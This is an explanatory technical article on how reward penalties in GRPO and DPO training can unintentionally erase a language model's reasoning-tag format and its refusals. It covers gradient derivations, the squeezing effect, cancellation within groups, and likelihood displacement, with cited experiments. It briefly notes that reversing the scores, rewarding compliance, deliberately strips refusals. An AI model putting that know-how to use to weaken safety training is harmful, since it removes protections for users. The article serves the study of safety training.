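# How penalising harmful outputs can erase a language model's response format and refusals

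## How training penalises an output

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time, and training sets the probability of each piece. The model usually learns first to predict ordinary text, mostly from the web, and then learns from example conversations to answer in a particular way. In many cases a third stage follows, in which the model produces its own answers, a scorer grades them, and the training program makes the good ones more probable and the bad ones less so. Developers use this stage partly to make models safer, for example by lowering the probability that a model explains how to build a weapon. But the usual penalty applies to the whole answer, including its layout and the way it opens and closes. Training can therefore unintentionally weaken other habits, including the response format and even the habit of refusing.

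Suppose developers have taught a model to write its reasoning between an opening tag and a closing tag, then give its answer. They have also taught it to refuse harmful requests. They now ask it for help breaking into a neighbour's email account and sample eight answers. Six refuse and two comply, and all eight use the tags correctly. A scorer gives each refusal 1 and each compliant answer 0, and the developers train the model on those scores. They want fewer compliant answers, with no change to how the model uses the tags.

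### Tokens and learning by imitation

The model reads and writes tokens: short words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and special markers. From the text so far it computes a vector, the hidden embedding, and from that vector a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats. For the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write the standard product over its tokens:

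$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<k}$ for the tokens before the $k$-th. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. This sum includes a term for each format token, which marks the required structure (the two tags in the example), as well as terms for the words.

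The model in the example learned both habits through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses by raising the probability of each of their tokens. In an exercise from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a one-billion-parameter base model at first rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed markers for who is speaking. After a few hundred steps of SFT, it answers concisely and stops where it should.

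SFT normally masks the prompt so that the model learns only from the response, and the later stages do the same. A penalty therefore directly changes the probability of a tag that the model has to write, but not of a marker that the software inserts before the model starts writing.

### One score for a whole answer

Reinforcement learning replaces the example response with a score. Its literature calls the model under training the policy, and the basic update, the policy gradient, is short:

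$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in parameter space that makes the response more probable. The advantage $A$ measures how much better or worse the response scored than some baseline. A positive $A$ makes the response more probable, a zero $A$ changes nothing, and a negative $A$, called a penalty or negative gradient, makes the response less probable. The formula does not distinguish the part of the response that caused the score from the rest.

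Algorithms differ in how they obtain the advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a second network to estimate a value at every token, so the advantage varies along the response. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which does without that network and compares each answer with the others sampled for the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

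In the example, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each refusal gets an advantage of +0.58 and each compliant answer gets −1.73. If only one of the eight answers had been compliant, its advantage would have been −2.65, and each refusal would have received +0.38. The penalty on each compliant answer therefore grows as such answers become rarer, even though the model is already behaving well most of the time.

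Basic GRPO then applies this one number to every token of the answer. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) describes this as giving all tokens of a completion the same credit when only the outcome is rewarded. Each token of the tags in the two compliant answers therefore gets −1.73, the same as each token of the instructions for breaking into the account. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each reasoning step, so the advantage varies within a response. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found the reverse case in mathematics training, where a sampled response had the right answer in the wrong output format and the penalty for the format also fell on the correct reasoning.

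### Why the tags do not always lose

The tags do not necessarily become less probable, because the six refusals also contain tags, and those get a positive push. The opening tag is the first token of all eight answers and follows the same prompt each time. The eight advantages add up to zero, so the pushes on the opening tag cancel exactly if tokens carry the same weight in every answer.

Standard GRPO spoils this a little by averaging over the length of each answer. *DaGRPO* (2025) gives the net update for a token $w$ that appears after the same history $h$ in a rewarded answer $o_j$ and a penalised answer $o_k$:

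$$\left(\frac{A_j}{|o_j|} + \frac{A_k}{|o_k|}\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w \mid h)$$

The update approaches zero when the two length-scaled advantages are similar in size. If the refusals in the example are 300 tokens long and the compliant answers are 100, the sum over all eight responses is negative and the opening tag loses probability. If the lengths are swapped, the tag gains probability, even though the quality of the format is the same in both cases.

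Cancellation fails more seriously when the format correlates with the score. Suppose three of the six refusals are bare one-line apologies without tags. The opening tag now gets three pushes of +0.58 and two of −1.73, a net penalty of about −1.73 before any correction for length, while the untagged openings get only upward pushes. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, state the general rule that the net update along any direction is the covariance between the advantage and the presence of that direction in the answers. The update therefore makes a habit less likely if it is more common in bad answers, but has no net effect on it if good and bad answers share it equally.

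They also measured single GRPO steps and found that nearly half of the tokens changed in probability in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage. Full GRPO put much less weight on template and formatting tokens than training on rewarded answers alone. The tests used mathematics problems, and the "template" group consisted of tokens such as symbols and determiners, so the results are indirect evidence about reasoning tags. They are still a good reason not to assume that the sign of the advantage determines whether a token becomes more or less likely.

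Training's effect on the closing tag is harder to predict. The tag follows different reasoning in every answer, so whether the updates that raise and lower its probability cancel out depends on how similarly the model represents those contexts.

### Brakes on the update

Training is on-policy when the responses come from the current model, and off-policy when they come from an older version or another source. GRPO is designed to be on-policy but is slightly off-policy in practice, because developers often take several gradient steps on one batch of responses. To limit the resulting drift, clipping compares a token's current probability with its probability when the batch was sampled. Once a penalised token's probability has fallen by more than a set fraction, its gradient becomes zero. Each new batch resets the comparison, so clipping limits how fast a tag's probability can fall but not how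 far it can fall over many batches.

The KL term (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the SFT model. It therefore pulls a learned format back towards the reference model's format when training shifts it. *DeepSeekMath* used a KL coefficient of 0.04. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, KL penalties have since become less common, and many set-ups for reasoning models switch them off. Doing so removes one protection for behaviour that the reward does not measure.

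### Penalties from pairs of answers

A penalty does not require a sampling loop. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, trains on pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

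where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ a number that sets how strongly the reference model constrains the result. The gradient pushes the preferred response up and the dispreferred one down. Both pushes are strong while the model ranks the pair wrongly and fade as the gap opens in the right direction. The pairs can come from the model itself, but DPO is off-policy by default, since it works through a fixed dataset.

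For the email prompt, a pair might consist of a tagged refusal and a tagged compliant answer. The opening tag has the same context in both, so its two terms cancel in the difference and the loss does not directly change the tag's probability. Once the answers diverge, this cancellation is not guaranteed. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two responses, which can widen while both become less likely. Razin and colleagues use "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the preferred response, which in this example is the refusal.

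### Four outcomes that look alike

A training run like the one in the example can end in several easily confused ways, partly because different outcomes can produce the same headline number.

Penalising harmful outputs may make a model stop using its response tags, a side effect called format unlearning that has occurred in several training runs. This can disrupt the safety measurement, because a scorer that extracts the answer from after the closing tag may have nothing to grade.

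A model may refuse less often after training meant to make it refuse more. In the best-known case, Razin and colleagues tried to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts through preference training, but its refusal rate on the SORRY-Bench test set fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

If someone reverses the scores, rewarding compliance and penalising refusals, a falling refusal rate means the training worked. The same is true if a developer penalises over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, and accepts some loss of caution. Deliberate removal can show how easily direct training weakens refusal, but it is not evidence that penalising harmful answers damages refusal by accident.

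Finally, training may fail to remove the harmful answers. GRPO gives no signal when all answers in a group score alike, so if all eight answers to the email prompt comply, every advantage is zero and none is penalised. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that a group contains both safe and unsafe answers as $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$, for $G$ answers that are each safe with probability $p$. With eight answers, about nine groups in ten are mixed when $p$ is 0.75, but only about one in three when $p$ is 0.05, so the prompts that most need correction are less likely to receive it. When the paper's models were trained on harmful prompts with a safe-or-unsafe reward, half of the eight-answer groups contained only unsafe answers. For one of the models, Qwen3-4B, ordinary GRPO reduced the rate of harmful responses on the HarmBench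 test only from 38.2% to 32.6%.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Mathematical derivations can show which way a single small update moves each probability, and why, but they rely on simplifying assumptions. Razin et al. and Deng et al. both treat the hidden embeddings as if training could adjust each one freely, whereas a real network computes all of them from shared parameters.

Single-update experiments test the derivations on real models. Deng and colleagues took one GRPO step on one question, measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answers, and restored the original parameters before moving to the next question. They then repeated this without the penalties. The comparison isolates what the penalty does in one step, but it does not show the cumulative effect of thousands of steps. Without the penalties, a single step often raised the probability of correct answers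 much more, but a full training run ended with average performance 1.3% lower.

Full training runs show whether a model loses its response format or its refusals. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because the reward, the mix of prompts and the KL term all affect the result at once. If the format tags disappear during a run, that points to the penalty only if a matching run without the penalty kept them.

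None of these methods can show whether training has erased a behaviour or only made it unlikely, because sampled answers look the same in both cases. To tell the difference, researchers have to examine the trained model's internal representations or test how much prompting or retraining it takes to bring the behaviour back.

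## Gradient theory of a single penalty

A response is a series of next-token choices, and the policy gradient acts on each choice separately, so a few lines of algebra can show what a penalty does to one of them. The algebra makes one large simplification by treating the token scores at a single position as numbers that training can change directly. It leaves out the shared parameters, through which a change at one position also affects other positions.

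### From scores to probabilities

Researchers call the score of a token its logit. Softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities. If the model samples token $y$, then

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}, \qquad \log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

Raising $z_y$ by a small amount raises $\log p_y$ by only $1-p_y$ times that amount, because the sum in the last term grows too. Raising the logit of some other token $v$ lowers $\log p_y$ by $p_v$ times the amount. A penalty takes a step of size $s$ in the direction that makes $y$ less probable:

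$$\Delta z_y = -s(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = +s\,p_v \quad (v \neq y)$$

The step size combines the learning rate with the size of the advantage. The penalised token's logit falls by exactly the total amount that the other logits rise, and the logit of the most likely other token rises the most.

The table shows three separate penalties, each on a choice between three tokens, with the penalised token first in each list. The numbers are calculated from the two formulas, not measured on a model, and use $s = 1$ so that the changes are large enough to see.

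| Penalised token | Probabilities before | Changes in logits | Probabilities after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (0.98) | 0.98, 0.015, 0.005 | −0.02, +0.015, +0.005 | 0.979, 0.016, 0.005 |
| Contested (0.5) | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −0.5, +0.3, +0.2 | 0.318, 0.425, 0.256 |
| Unlikely (0.01) | 0.01, 0.9, 0.09 | −0.99, +0.9, +0.09 | 0.002, 0.956, 0.043 |

The confident token could be the opening tag in the email example, which the model writes almost every time after SFT. A penalty that removes more than a third of a contested token's probability removes less than a thousandth of the tag's. So although every token of an answer gets the same advantage, the penalty changes probabilities most where the model was undecided, for example at the word where an answer turns towards refusing or complying.

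### The squeezing effect

Penalising an unlikely token moves probability to the most likely token and away from the other alternatives, even though the penalised token has almost no probability to redistribute. This is called the squeezing effect. In the table, the most likely token rises from 0.9 to 0.956, while the alternative that started at 0.09 loses more than half its probability, although it was not penalised. Both tokens' logits increase, but the most likely token's increases ten times as much, and softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

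The effect could matter for refusals. Suppose a cleverly worded harmful request leads a model to start an ordinary compliant answer with probability 0.9, a refusal with probability 0.09 and an unusual compliant answer with probability 0.01. If the scorer correctly penalises the unusual answer, the probability of a refusal falls by half and ordinary compliance becomes more likely.

For a small step, the same algebra gives the change for any token $v$ other than the penalised one:

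$$\Delta \log p_v \approx s\Big(p_v + p_y - \sum_u p_u^2\Big)$$

The sum of squares is close to 1 when one token dominates and close to 0 when the probability is widely spread. An unpenalised token loses probability when its probability plus the penalised token's is less than this sum. For the alternative at 0.09, the two probabilities add up to 0.10, while the sum of squares is about 0.82. Squeezing cannot happen when the penalised token is the most probable one, because the sum of squares is then never larger than $p_y$, so a small penalty raises every alternative. Cheng and colleagues derive an expression for how the update on one token changes another, which reduces to this formula for two different tokens in the same context.

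The squeeze therefore raises the probability of a format that the model writes by default. For example, if the tag has probability 0.98 and the penalty falls on a rare untagged opening with probability 0.005, the tag's probability rises to about 0.994. A format that the model uses only sometimes, in a context where it usually does something else, can lose probability even if no penalised answer contains it.

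*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) described the squeezing effect, mainly to explain odd behaviour in DPO. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), puts the effect into a framework that covers SFT, DPO and GRPO, and attributes it to "improperly applied gradient ascent". Gradient ascent here means a training step that increases the loss on an example. *SPS* (Steering Probability Squeezing; Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning and argues that squeezing is one reason why trained models explore so few different solutions to a problem.

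Squeezing is a real effect, but the *SPS* proof does not establish it as written. *SPS* lowers only the penalised token's logit, then concludes that nearly all the other tokens lose probability. With that change alone, they would all gain probability by the same factor. In the example, the favourite would go from 0.9 to about 0.906 and the alternative from 0.09 to about 0.091. Squeezing comes from the other half of the gradient, which raises the remaining logits in proportion to their probabilities.

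The paper's direct measurement is also weak evidence. Huo and colleagues had each model answer competition problems by always choosing the most likely token, and recorded the average log-probability of the answers. On the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, it rose from −124.3 before training to −122.4 after GRPO, and stayed at −124.3 with their own method. Squeezing should raise this average, but rewarding good answers can raise it too. On the 2025 problems, the paper gives the same value to seven decimal places for GRPO, their own method and a third algorithm, which looks like a mistake in the table.

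### How often a penalty falls on each token

The formulas so far describe a token that the model has already sampled. In on-policy training the model has to produce a token before the scorer can penalise it, so the average effect also depends on how often it does. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive a version with an extra factor of $p_y$:

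$$\Delta z_y \propto -p_y(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_v \propto +p_y\,p_v$$

The factor appears because they differentiate the token's probability instead of its logarithm, which is correct when averaging over everything the model might produce. But the loss they trained with divides each token's probability by its value at sampling time, as PPO and GRPO do. On the first step of a batch, this division removes the extra factor, so an answer the model has just produced follows the earlier formula.

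Averaged in this way, the logit of the contested token falls by 0.25, that of the tag by about 0.02 and that of the unlikely token by about 0.01. Squeezing almost disappears from the example because the model produces the unlikely token only once in a hundred tries, so the favourite's probability rises only from 0.9 to about 0.901. Squeezing can still do harm in on-policy training, since a large vocabulary contains many unlikely tokens. Huo and colleagues make the same point about whole responses. Each improbable response is rare, but there are so many that a batch will usually contain some.

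Zhu and colleagues consider the redistribution a strength because a penalty on a wrong answer passes probability to alternatives that were already likely under the model, which they say keeps its answers diverse. Huo and colleagues start from nearly the same gradient but warn that the penalty can reduce diversity. They can both be right under the formula for small steps, since a penalty on a high-probability mistake spreads probability over the alternatives, while a penalty on a low-probability mistake concentrates it on the most probable answer. The effect of training on diversity therefore depends on which kind of mistake the scorer penalises more.

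Off-policy training lacks this limit. DPO keeps penalising the dispreferred responses in its dataset, with decreasing strength, even after the model has stopped producing them. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured the effect on Pythia-410M, a small open model. DPO lowered the log-likelihood of dispreferred responses by 26.35, as intended, but it also lowered that of preferred responses by 11.90, while that of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85. They found a similar shift in multiclass logistic regression, so a softmax output can produce the pattern even without a deep network.

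They also tested a remedy that follows from the theory, a "gate" on the term for the dispreferred response. The gate multiplies this term by a factor that stays near one while the response is reasonably probable. In the main version, the factor drops once the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities falls below about 0.10. With this version, preferred responses gained 1.17 instead of losing 11.90. The gap between preferred and dispreferred responses still widened, but by 8.48 instead of 14.45.

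The result fits the claim that penalising a response harms other responses most when the penalised response is already improbable. But it does not separate this cause from another, because the gate also slows the growth of the gap in the loss, which keeps the upward push on preferred responses strong for longer. Cal-DPO, an existing method that steers the gap towards a fixed target, had almost the same effect on preferred responses (a gain of 1.03) without a gate.

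### Why a slipping token slips faster

The push on a token's logit is scaled by $1-p$, the model's distance from certainty, so it is small for a confident token and grows as the token loses probability. A penalty of size 1 lowers the logit by 0.02 at $p=0.98$, by 0.1 at $p=0.9$ and by 0.5 at $p=0.5$. A model can learn a lot from having written the tag if it does so half the time, but hardly anything if it always does.

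Repeated penalties therefore lower the tag's probability slowly at first, then faster. Suppose the rest of the probability is spread over so many tokens that their logits hardly move, and that nothing pushes the tag's probability back up. By direct calculation, it then takes about 43 penalties of size 1 to lower the tag's probability from 0.98 to 0.9, and only about 11 more to lower it to 0.5. A graph of format compliance would show a long flat stretch followed by a sudden drop, even though every penalty was the same size.

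Zhu and colleagues present the factor as a safeguard that lets training penalise a mistake without erasing basic knowledge such as grammar, which a model expresses through tokens it is nearly certain of. They also report that performance declined after hundreds of steps of training on penalised answers alone, and suggest that the safeguard may not be enough over long runs. The decline is consistent with a safeguard that protects tokens less as the model becomes less certain of them, although they did not trace it to confident tokens in particular.

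An entropy bonus can also lower the probability of a confident token. Some developers add this bonus to reward the model for spreading probability more evenly, and Zhu and colleagues show that it pushes down hardest on tokens that are much more probable than average. With a weight of 1, it would lower the logit of the tag with probability 0.98 by about 0.087, over four times as much as a direct penalty. They used a weight of only 0.0001, so its effect in a single update is negligible, but it applies even when the model gives no bad answers.

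### How the pushes on a shared token cancel

The analysis so far considers each penalty's effect on the tag in isolation. In on-policy training, updates from other answers usually oppose that effect.

Part of this balance comes from sampling. Suppose a scorer penalises every answer equally, whatever its format. In 98% of samples the model writes the tag, and the tag's logit falls by 0.02. In the other 2% the model opens some other way, the penalty falls on that opening, and the tag's logit rises by 0.98. The average change is zero. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) gives the general form of this standard result: a baseline that does not depend on which token the model samples adds nothing to the expected gradient, because the probabilities add up to one. But the balance depends on rare samples. Only about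 18% of groups of ten answers would contain an untagged opening, so the tag's logit would fall slightly in most groups and rise by a larger amount in the rest.

GRPO adds a second kind of balance, which holds within each group and does not depend on drawing a rare sample. For example, on a prompt that the model handles worse than the one about the neighbour's email, four out of ten answers might refuse and score 1, while six comply and score 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each refusal has an advantage of about +1.22 and each compliant answer about −0.82. The four refusals total about +4.9 and the six compliant answers about −4.9, so they cancel. Mishra and colleagues prove that the advantages in a group always add up to zero, because subtracting the mean leaves numbers that sum to zero and dividing by the standard deviation does not change this.

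So the net direct push on an opening tag that all ten answers share is zero, as it was in the group of eight:

$$s(1-p)\sum_{i=1}^{10} A_i = 0$$

This holds whatever the tag's probability is, so unlike the factor $1-p$ it also protects a tag that the model is unsure of. It is easier to see why if one writes the whole update for the group as a difference between averages. Let $\psi$ be the gradient of an answer's log-probability. For $k$ successes among $G$ answers, the advantages give

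$$\sum_i A_i \psi_i = \sqrt{k(G-k)}\,\big(\bar\psi_{\text{success}} - \bar\psi_{\text{failure}}\big)$$

With four successes and six failures, the factor in front is again 4.9. The subtraction cancels anything that successes and failures have in common and leaves what distinguishes refusals from compliant answers, which is what the developers wanted to train.

### What breaks the cancellation

The cancellation is exact only if the ten pushes have equal weight, act on the same token in the same context, and are applied in the same update. Training programs often violate one of these conditions.

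Standard GRPO averages over the length of each response, so the opening tag no longer has equal weight in every response. With refusals of 300 tokens and compliant answers of 100, as in the earlier example, the upward pushes on the tag total $4 \times 1.22 / 300 \approx 0.016$ and the downward pushes total $6 \times 0.82 / 100 \approx 0.049$, which leaves two thirds of the penalty. The factor $1-p$ still applies, so a tag with probability 0.98 receives only a fiftieth of that remainder. Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization (DAPO), a variant of GRPO, instead averages over all tokens in the group. This gives every token the same weight, so the pushes on the opening tag cancel again.

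The pushes on the closing tag, which follows different reasoning in each answer, can offset each other only through what the contexts have in common. Cheng and colleagues estimate the strength of that link from the gradient of the model's last layer. For the same token in two contexts, where the model gives it probabilities $p$ and $p'$, the link is

$$\langle h, h' \rangle\,(1-p)(1-p')$$

where the first factor measures how similar the hidden embeddings are. If the model is nearly certain of the closing tag in both places, at 0.98, the second part is 0.0004. If both probabilities are 0.5, it is 0.25, or 625 times as much. For a confident tag the offsetting between answers is therefore very weak, but so is its exposure to penalties from elsewhere.

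Cheng and colleagues tested the formula by leaving selected tokens out of an update and comparing a chosen token's probability with its probability after the full update. Leaving out tokens that matched the chosen token, when the model had predicted both with low confidence, made the chosen token less probable in about 75% of cases. Leaving out random tokens did so in about 50% of cases, as expected by chance. The formula therefore identifies tokens that affect each other, at least in mathematics training.

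GRPO's clipping can break the cancellation between rewards and penalties on a shared token that the model already gives a high probability, but only by removing the penalties and leaving the rewards in place. The probability ratio that GRPO clips is the same for all ten copies of the opening tag. With the usual limit of 20%, clipping removes the penalties on a tag sampled at 0.98 if its probability falls below about 0.78 within one batch. It would remove the rewards only if the probability rose by more than 20%, which is impossible from 0.98.

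The closing tag does not have this guarantee, since its ratio can differ from answer to answer. No tag has it under Group Sequence Policy Optimization, which clips whole responses and so can drop a refusal from the update, including its tags, while keeping the compliant answers.

Discarding samples after computing the advantages can stop the advantages from summing to zero. If a developer discards two of the four refusals, perhaps because they ran over a length limit, the advantages of the remaining eight answers add up to −2.45. DAPO's filter avoids this problem because it discards whole prompts on which every answer succeeded or every answer failed, and the advantages for those prompts are all zero.

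Spreading samples over several updates is a less obvious way to lose them. Cheng and colleagues note that most training software splits a batch at random. In their experiments, each batch of 1,024 answers was split into four updates of 256, so answers to one prompt could end up in different updates. An update with two of the compliant answers and none of the refusals would push the tag down by 1.63 (before the factor $1-p$), with nothing to offset it. Later updates would include the missing refusals, but the parameters would have changed by then, so the correction would not be exact.

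Deliberately putting rewarded and penalised answers into separate updates made the split worse, and performance dropped. Keeping all answers to a prompt together, and balancing good and bad answers in each update, raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics benchmarks from 37.8% to 45.0%. The gain on Qwen3-4B-Base was smaller, from 49.1% to 50.8%. These scores measure correct answers, so they show that broken cancellation can hurt training, but not that it makes a model lose its response format.

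Even when the cancellation fails, a tag with probability 0.98 receives only a fiftieth of the remaining push, so it would take many penalties in the same direction to bring that probability down. Direct penalisation alone therefore does not readily explain how a model loses a format that it produces with high probability, but it could explain the loss of a less probable one. A model may write its tags 98% of the time on ordinary questions and much less often on the harmful prompts used for safety training, if its SFT examples contained few such prompts. The tag's probability on those prompts before reinforcement learning starts is easy to measure and would show whether direct penalties are a plausible cause.

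## How a penalty on one response lowers the probability of another

The calculations so far left out the parameters that all positions share. A penalty on a compliant answer changes these parameters, which also shifts the probability of refusals, including those the model never sampled.

Razin and colleagues and Deng and colleagues analyse this interference with the same simplified model. It keeps only the last step of the network, where the hidden embedding $h$ of the text so far meets a table of output vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. The logit of token $v$ is the inner product of its output vector with the hidden embedding:

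$$z_v = \langle W_v, h\rangle$$

An inner product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when both vectors are long and point in similar directions. The simplified model treats the output vectors and every hidden embedding as parameters that training can adjust directly. This leaves out nearly all of the network but makes the interference simple enough to calculate.

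### From one context to another

Suppose a penalty of size $s$ falls on token $y$ in a context with hidden embedding $h$. It changes the output vector of every token $v$ by

$$\Delta W_v = -s\,(\mathbb{1}[v=y]-p_v)\,h$$

The bracket is the model's prediction error for that token: $1-p_y$ for the penalised token and $-p_v$ for every other. These are the same amounts as in the earlier formula for logits, but the output vectors serve all contexts. In a second context with hidden embedding $h'$, the logits therefore change too:

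$$\Delta z'_v = -s\,(\mathbb{1}[v=y]-p_v)\,\langle h,h'\rangle$$

The changes to the first context also apply to the second, scaled by how similar their two hidden embeddings are. The penalty has no effect on the second context if the embeddings are at right angles, and affects both contexts almost equally if they are nearly the same.

What this does to a particular token $y'$ in the second context also depends on the model's errors there. For a small step, its log-probability changes by

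$$\Delta \log p'_{y'} \approx -s\,\alpha\,\langle h,h'\rangle$$

where $\alpha$ is the inner product of the two lists of prediction errors. Deng and colleagues call such numbers error-similarity weights, and they lie between −2 and 2.

Two solutions to a counting problem illustrate the weights $\alpha$. Suppose the correct solution ends in "9" and the wrong one in "8", and the model gave each digit a probability of 0.5 in both places. The errors for "9" and "8" are (0.5, −0.5) in the correct solution and (−0.5, 0.5) in the wrong one, so $\alpha$ is −0.5. If the hidden embeddings are similar, penalising the "8" makes the "9" more likely, as intended. But suppose both solutions also contain the word "therefore", and the model gave "therefore" and "so" a probability of 0.5 each. The errors for these two words are (0.5, −0.5) in both solutions, so $\alpha$ is +0.5, and penalising the wrong solution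 makes "therefore" less likely in the correct one.

Cheng and colleagues estimated the link between matching tokens as $(1-p)(1-p')$, which is the main part of this weight. The full weight also includes a contribution from tokens that the model gave some probability to but did not write.

That extra contribution matters for format tags. Suppose the model writes the opening tag with probability 0.98 and otherwise starts with "I", as in "I can't help with that". A direct penalty on the tag has a weight of 0.0008. After the tag, the model chooses between "Sure" and "I" with equal probability, writes "Sure", and receives a penalty for complying. This second penalty affects the tag with a weight of 0.01, which is 12.5 times as large. It is meant to make "I" more likely after the tag, but it also makes the model more likely to skip the tag and start with "I".

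Rewarding a refusal that starts with "I" has the same side effect, so the rewards and penalties add up instead of cancelling. This could be how a model loses a tag it is nearly certain to produce, which direct penalties could not easily explain. The explanation is only a calculation, since neither study measured interference with reasoning tags. The hidden embeddings before and after the tag would also have to be similar, and the effect weakens the more they differ.

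### When the preferred token loses too

DPO also pushes the preferred response up, but interference can outweigh this push, so that the response loses probability. Formally, likelihood displacement occurs when training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses. Razin and colleagues call it benign if the probability goes to responses that are just as good, such as "yes" instead of "Yes", and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as compliance instead of refusal.

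Ren and Sutherland had suggested the squeezing effect as the cause. Razin and colleagues show that it is not enough on its own. They consider a single prompt with one preferred and one dispreferred token, and hold the hidden embedding fixed so that training can change only the output vectors. The log-probability of the preferred token then changes at a rate proportional to

$$(1-p_w+p_l)\,\lVert h\rVert^2$$

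where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred tokens. This is never negative, so the push on the preferred token always makes up for the squeeze. The proof covers training on one pair only. With several prompts, the shared output vectors link them to each other, which may be why Mouiche and Bahi still found preferred responses losing probability in logistic regression.

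The result changes once training can also move the hidden embedding. DPO moves it in the direction $W_w - W_l$, the preferred token's output vector minus the dispreferred one's. This widens the gap between the two tokens, but a third token's output vector may lie further in that direction than the preferred token's.

The table shows an invented example with three tokens and two-dimensional vectors. The model should prefer "No" to "Never", the hidden embedding starts at (0, 1), and the step size is 0.1.

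| Token | Output vector | Probability before | After, with embedding fixed | After, with both trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−1, 2) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Never (dispreferred) | (−3, 0) | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Yes | (1, 2) | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

"No" and "Never" both have a negative first coordinate, which could stand for disagreement. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes this shared disagreement and gives (2, 2), whose first coordinate is positive. Moving the hidden embedding in this direction raises the logit of "Yes" more than that of "No". The model learns to prefer "No" to "Never", but it also becomes more likely to answer "Yes".

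This can happen with the output vectors of real models. Razin and colleagues separated the difference between the two tokens' output vectors into a part parallel to the preferred token's vector and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was larger for all six combinations of model and token pair in their main experiment. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, the perpendicular part measured 3.14 and the parallel part 0.16.

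### Training on a single prompt

To test whether displacement needs long responses or large datasets, Razin and colleagues ran DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt contained a statement about whether the ends justify the means and asked whether the model would say it. They first gave OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B one pass of SFT on 1,000 such prompts with one-word answers, then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt with one preferred and one dispreferred token. They made ten runs for each combination and dropped any run in which the loss rose at any step, so that unstable training could not explain the result.

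The preferred token lost probability at some point in every combination. The average fall ranged from 0.21 to 0.96.

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Largest fall of the preferred token | Its net change by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.69 (from 0.96 to 0.27) | +0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.84 (from 0.85 to 0.01) | not given for most runs |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.22 (from 0.99 to 0.77) | +0.71 |
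| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.21 (from 0.65 to 0.44) | +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.96 (from 0.99 to 0.03) | not given |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.59 (from 0.98 to 0.39) | +0.86 |

The last column comes from the paper's appendix, which lists the three tokens that gained most in each run. Each reported fall is the largest between any two steps, so it can start from a peak that the token reached during training. In Gemma-2B, for example, the reported fall for "No" starts at 0.65, but the token's probability had gained 0.84 by the last step, so it must have started training at 0.16 or lower. In at least four of the six combinations, the preferred token's probability ended well above where it began. The paper defines displacement by comparing the end of training with the start, so those runs show no displacement at step 100.

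The best-known result from these tests, that preferring "No" to "Never" raises the probability of "Yes", was also temporary in OLMo-1B. After five steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average and was among the main gainers in all eight stable runs. "No" was also among the main gainers in half of the runs, so it cannot have been the source of all the probability that "Yes" gained. After 25 steps, "Yes" was no longer among the main gainers, and a lower-case "no" with a space before it had gained 0.90.

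The experiments show that a preferred token can lose nearly all its probability while DPO's loss keeps falling, even when training uses a single prompt and short responses. They also show that a token with the opposite meaning can temporarily gain probability. A developer who stops training at that point could end up with a model in that state. But the experiments are weaker evidence that DPO leaves the preferred answer less likely than it was at the start.

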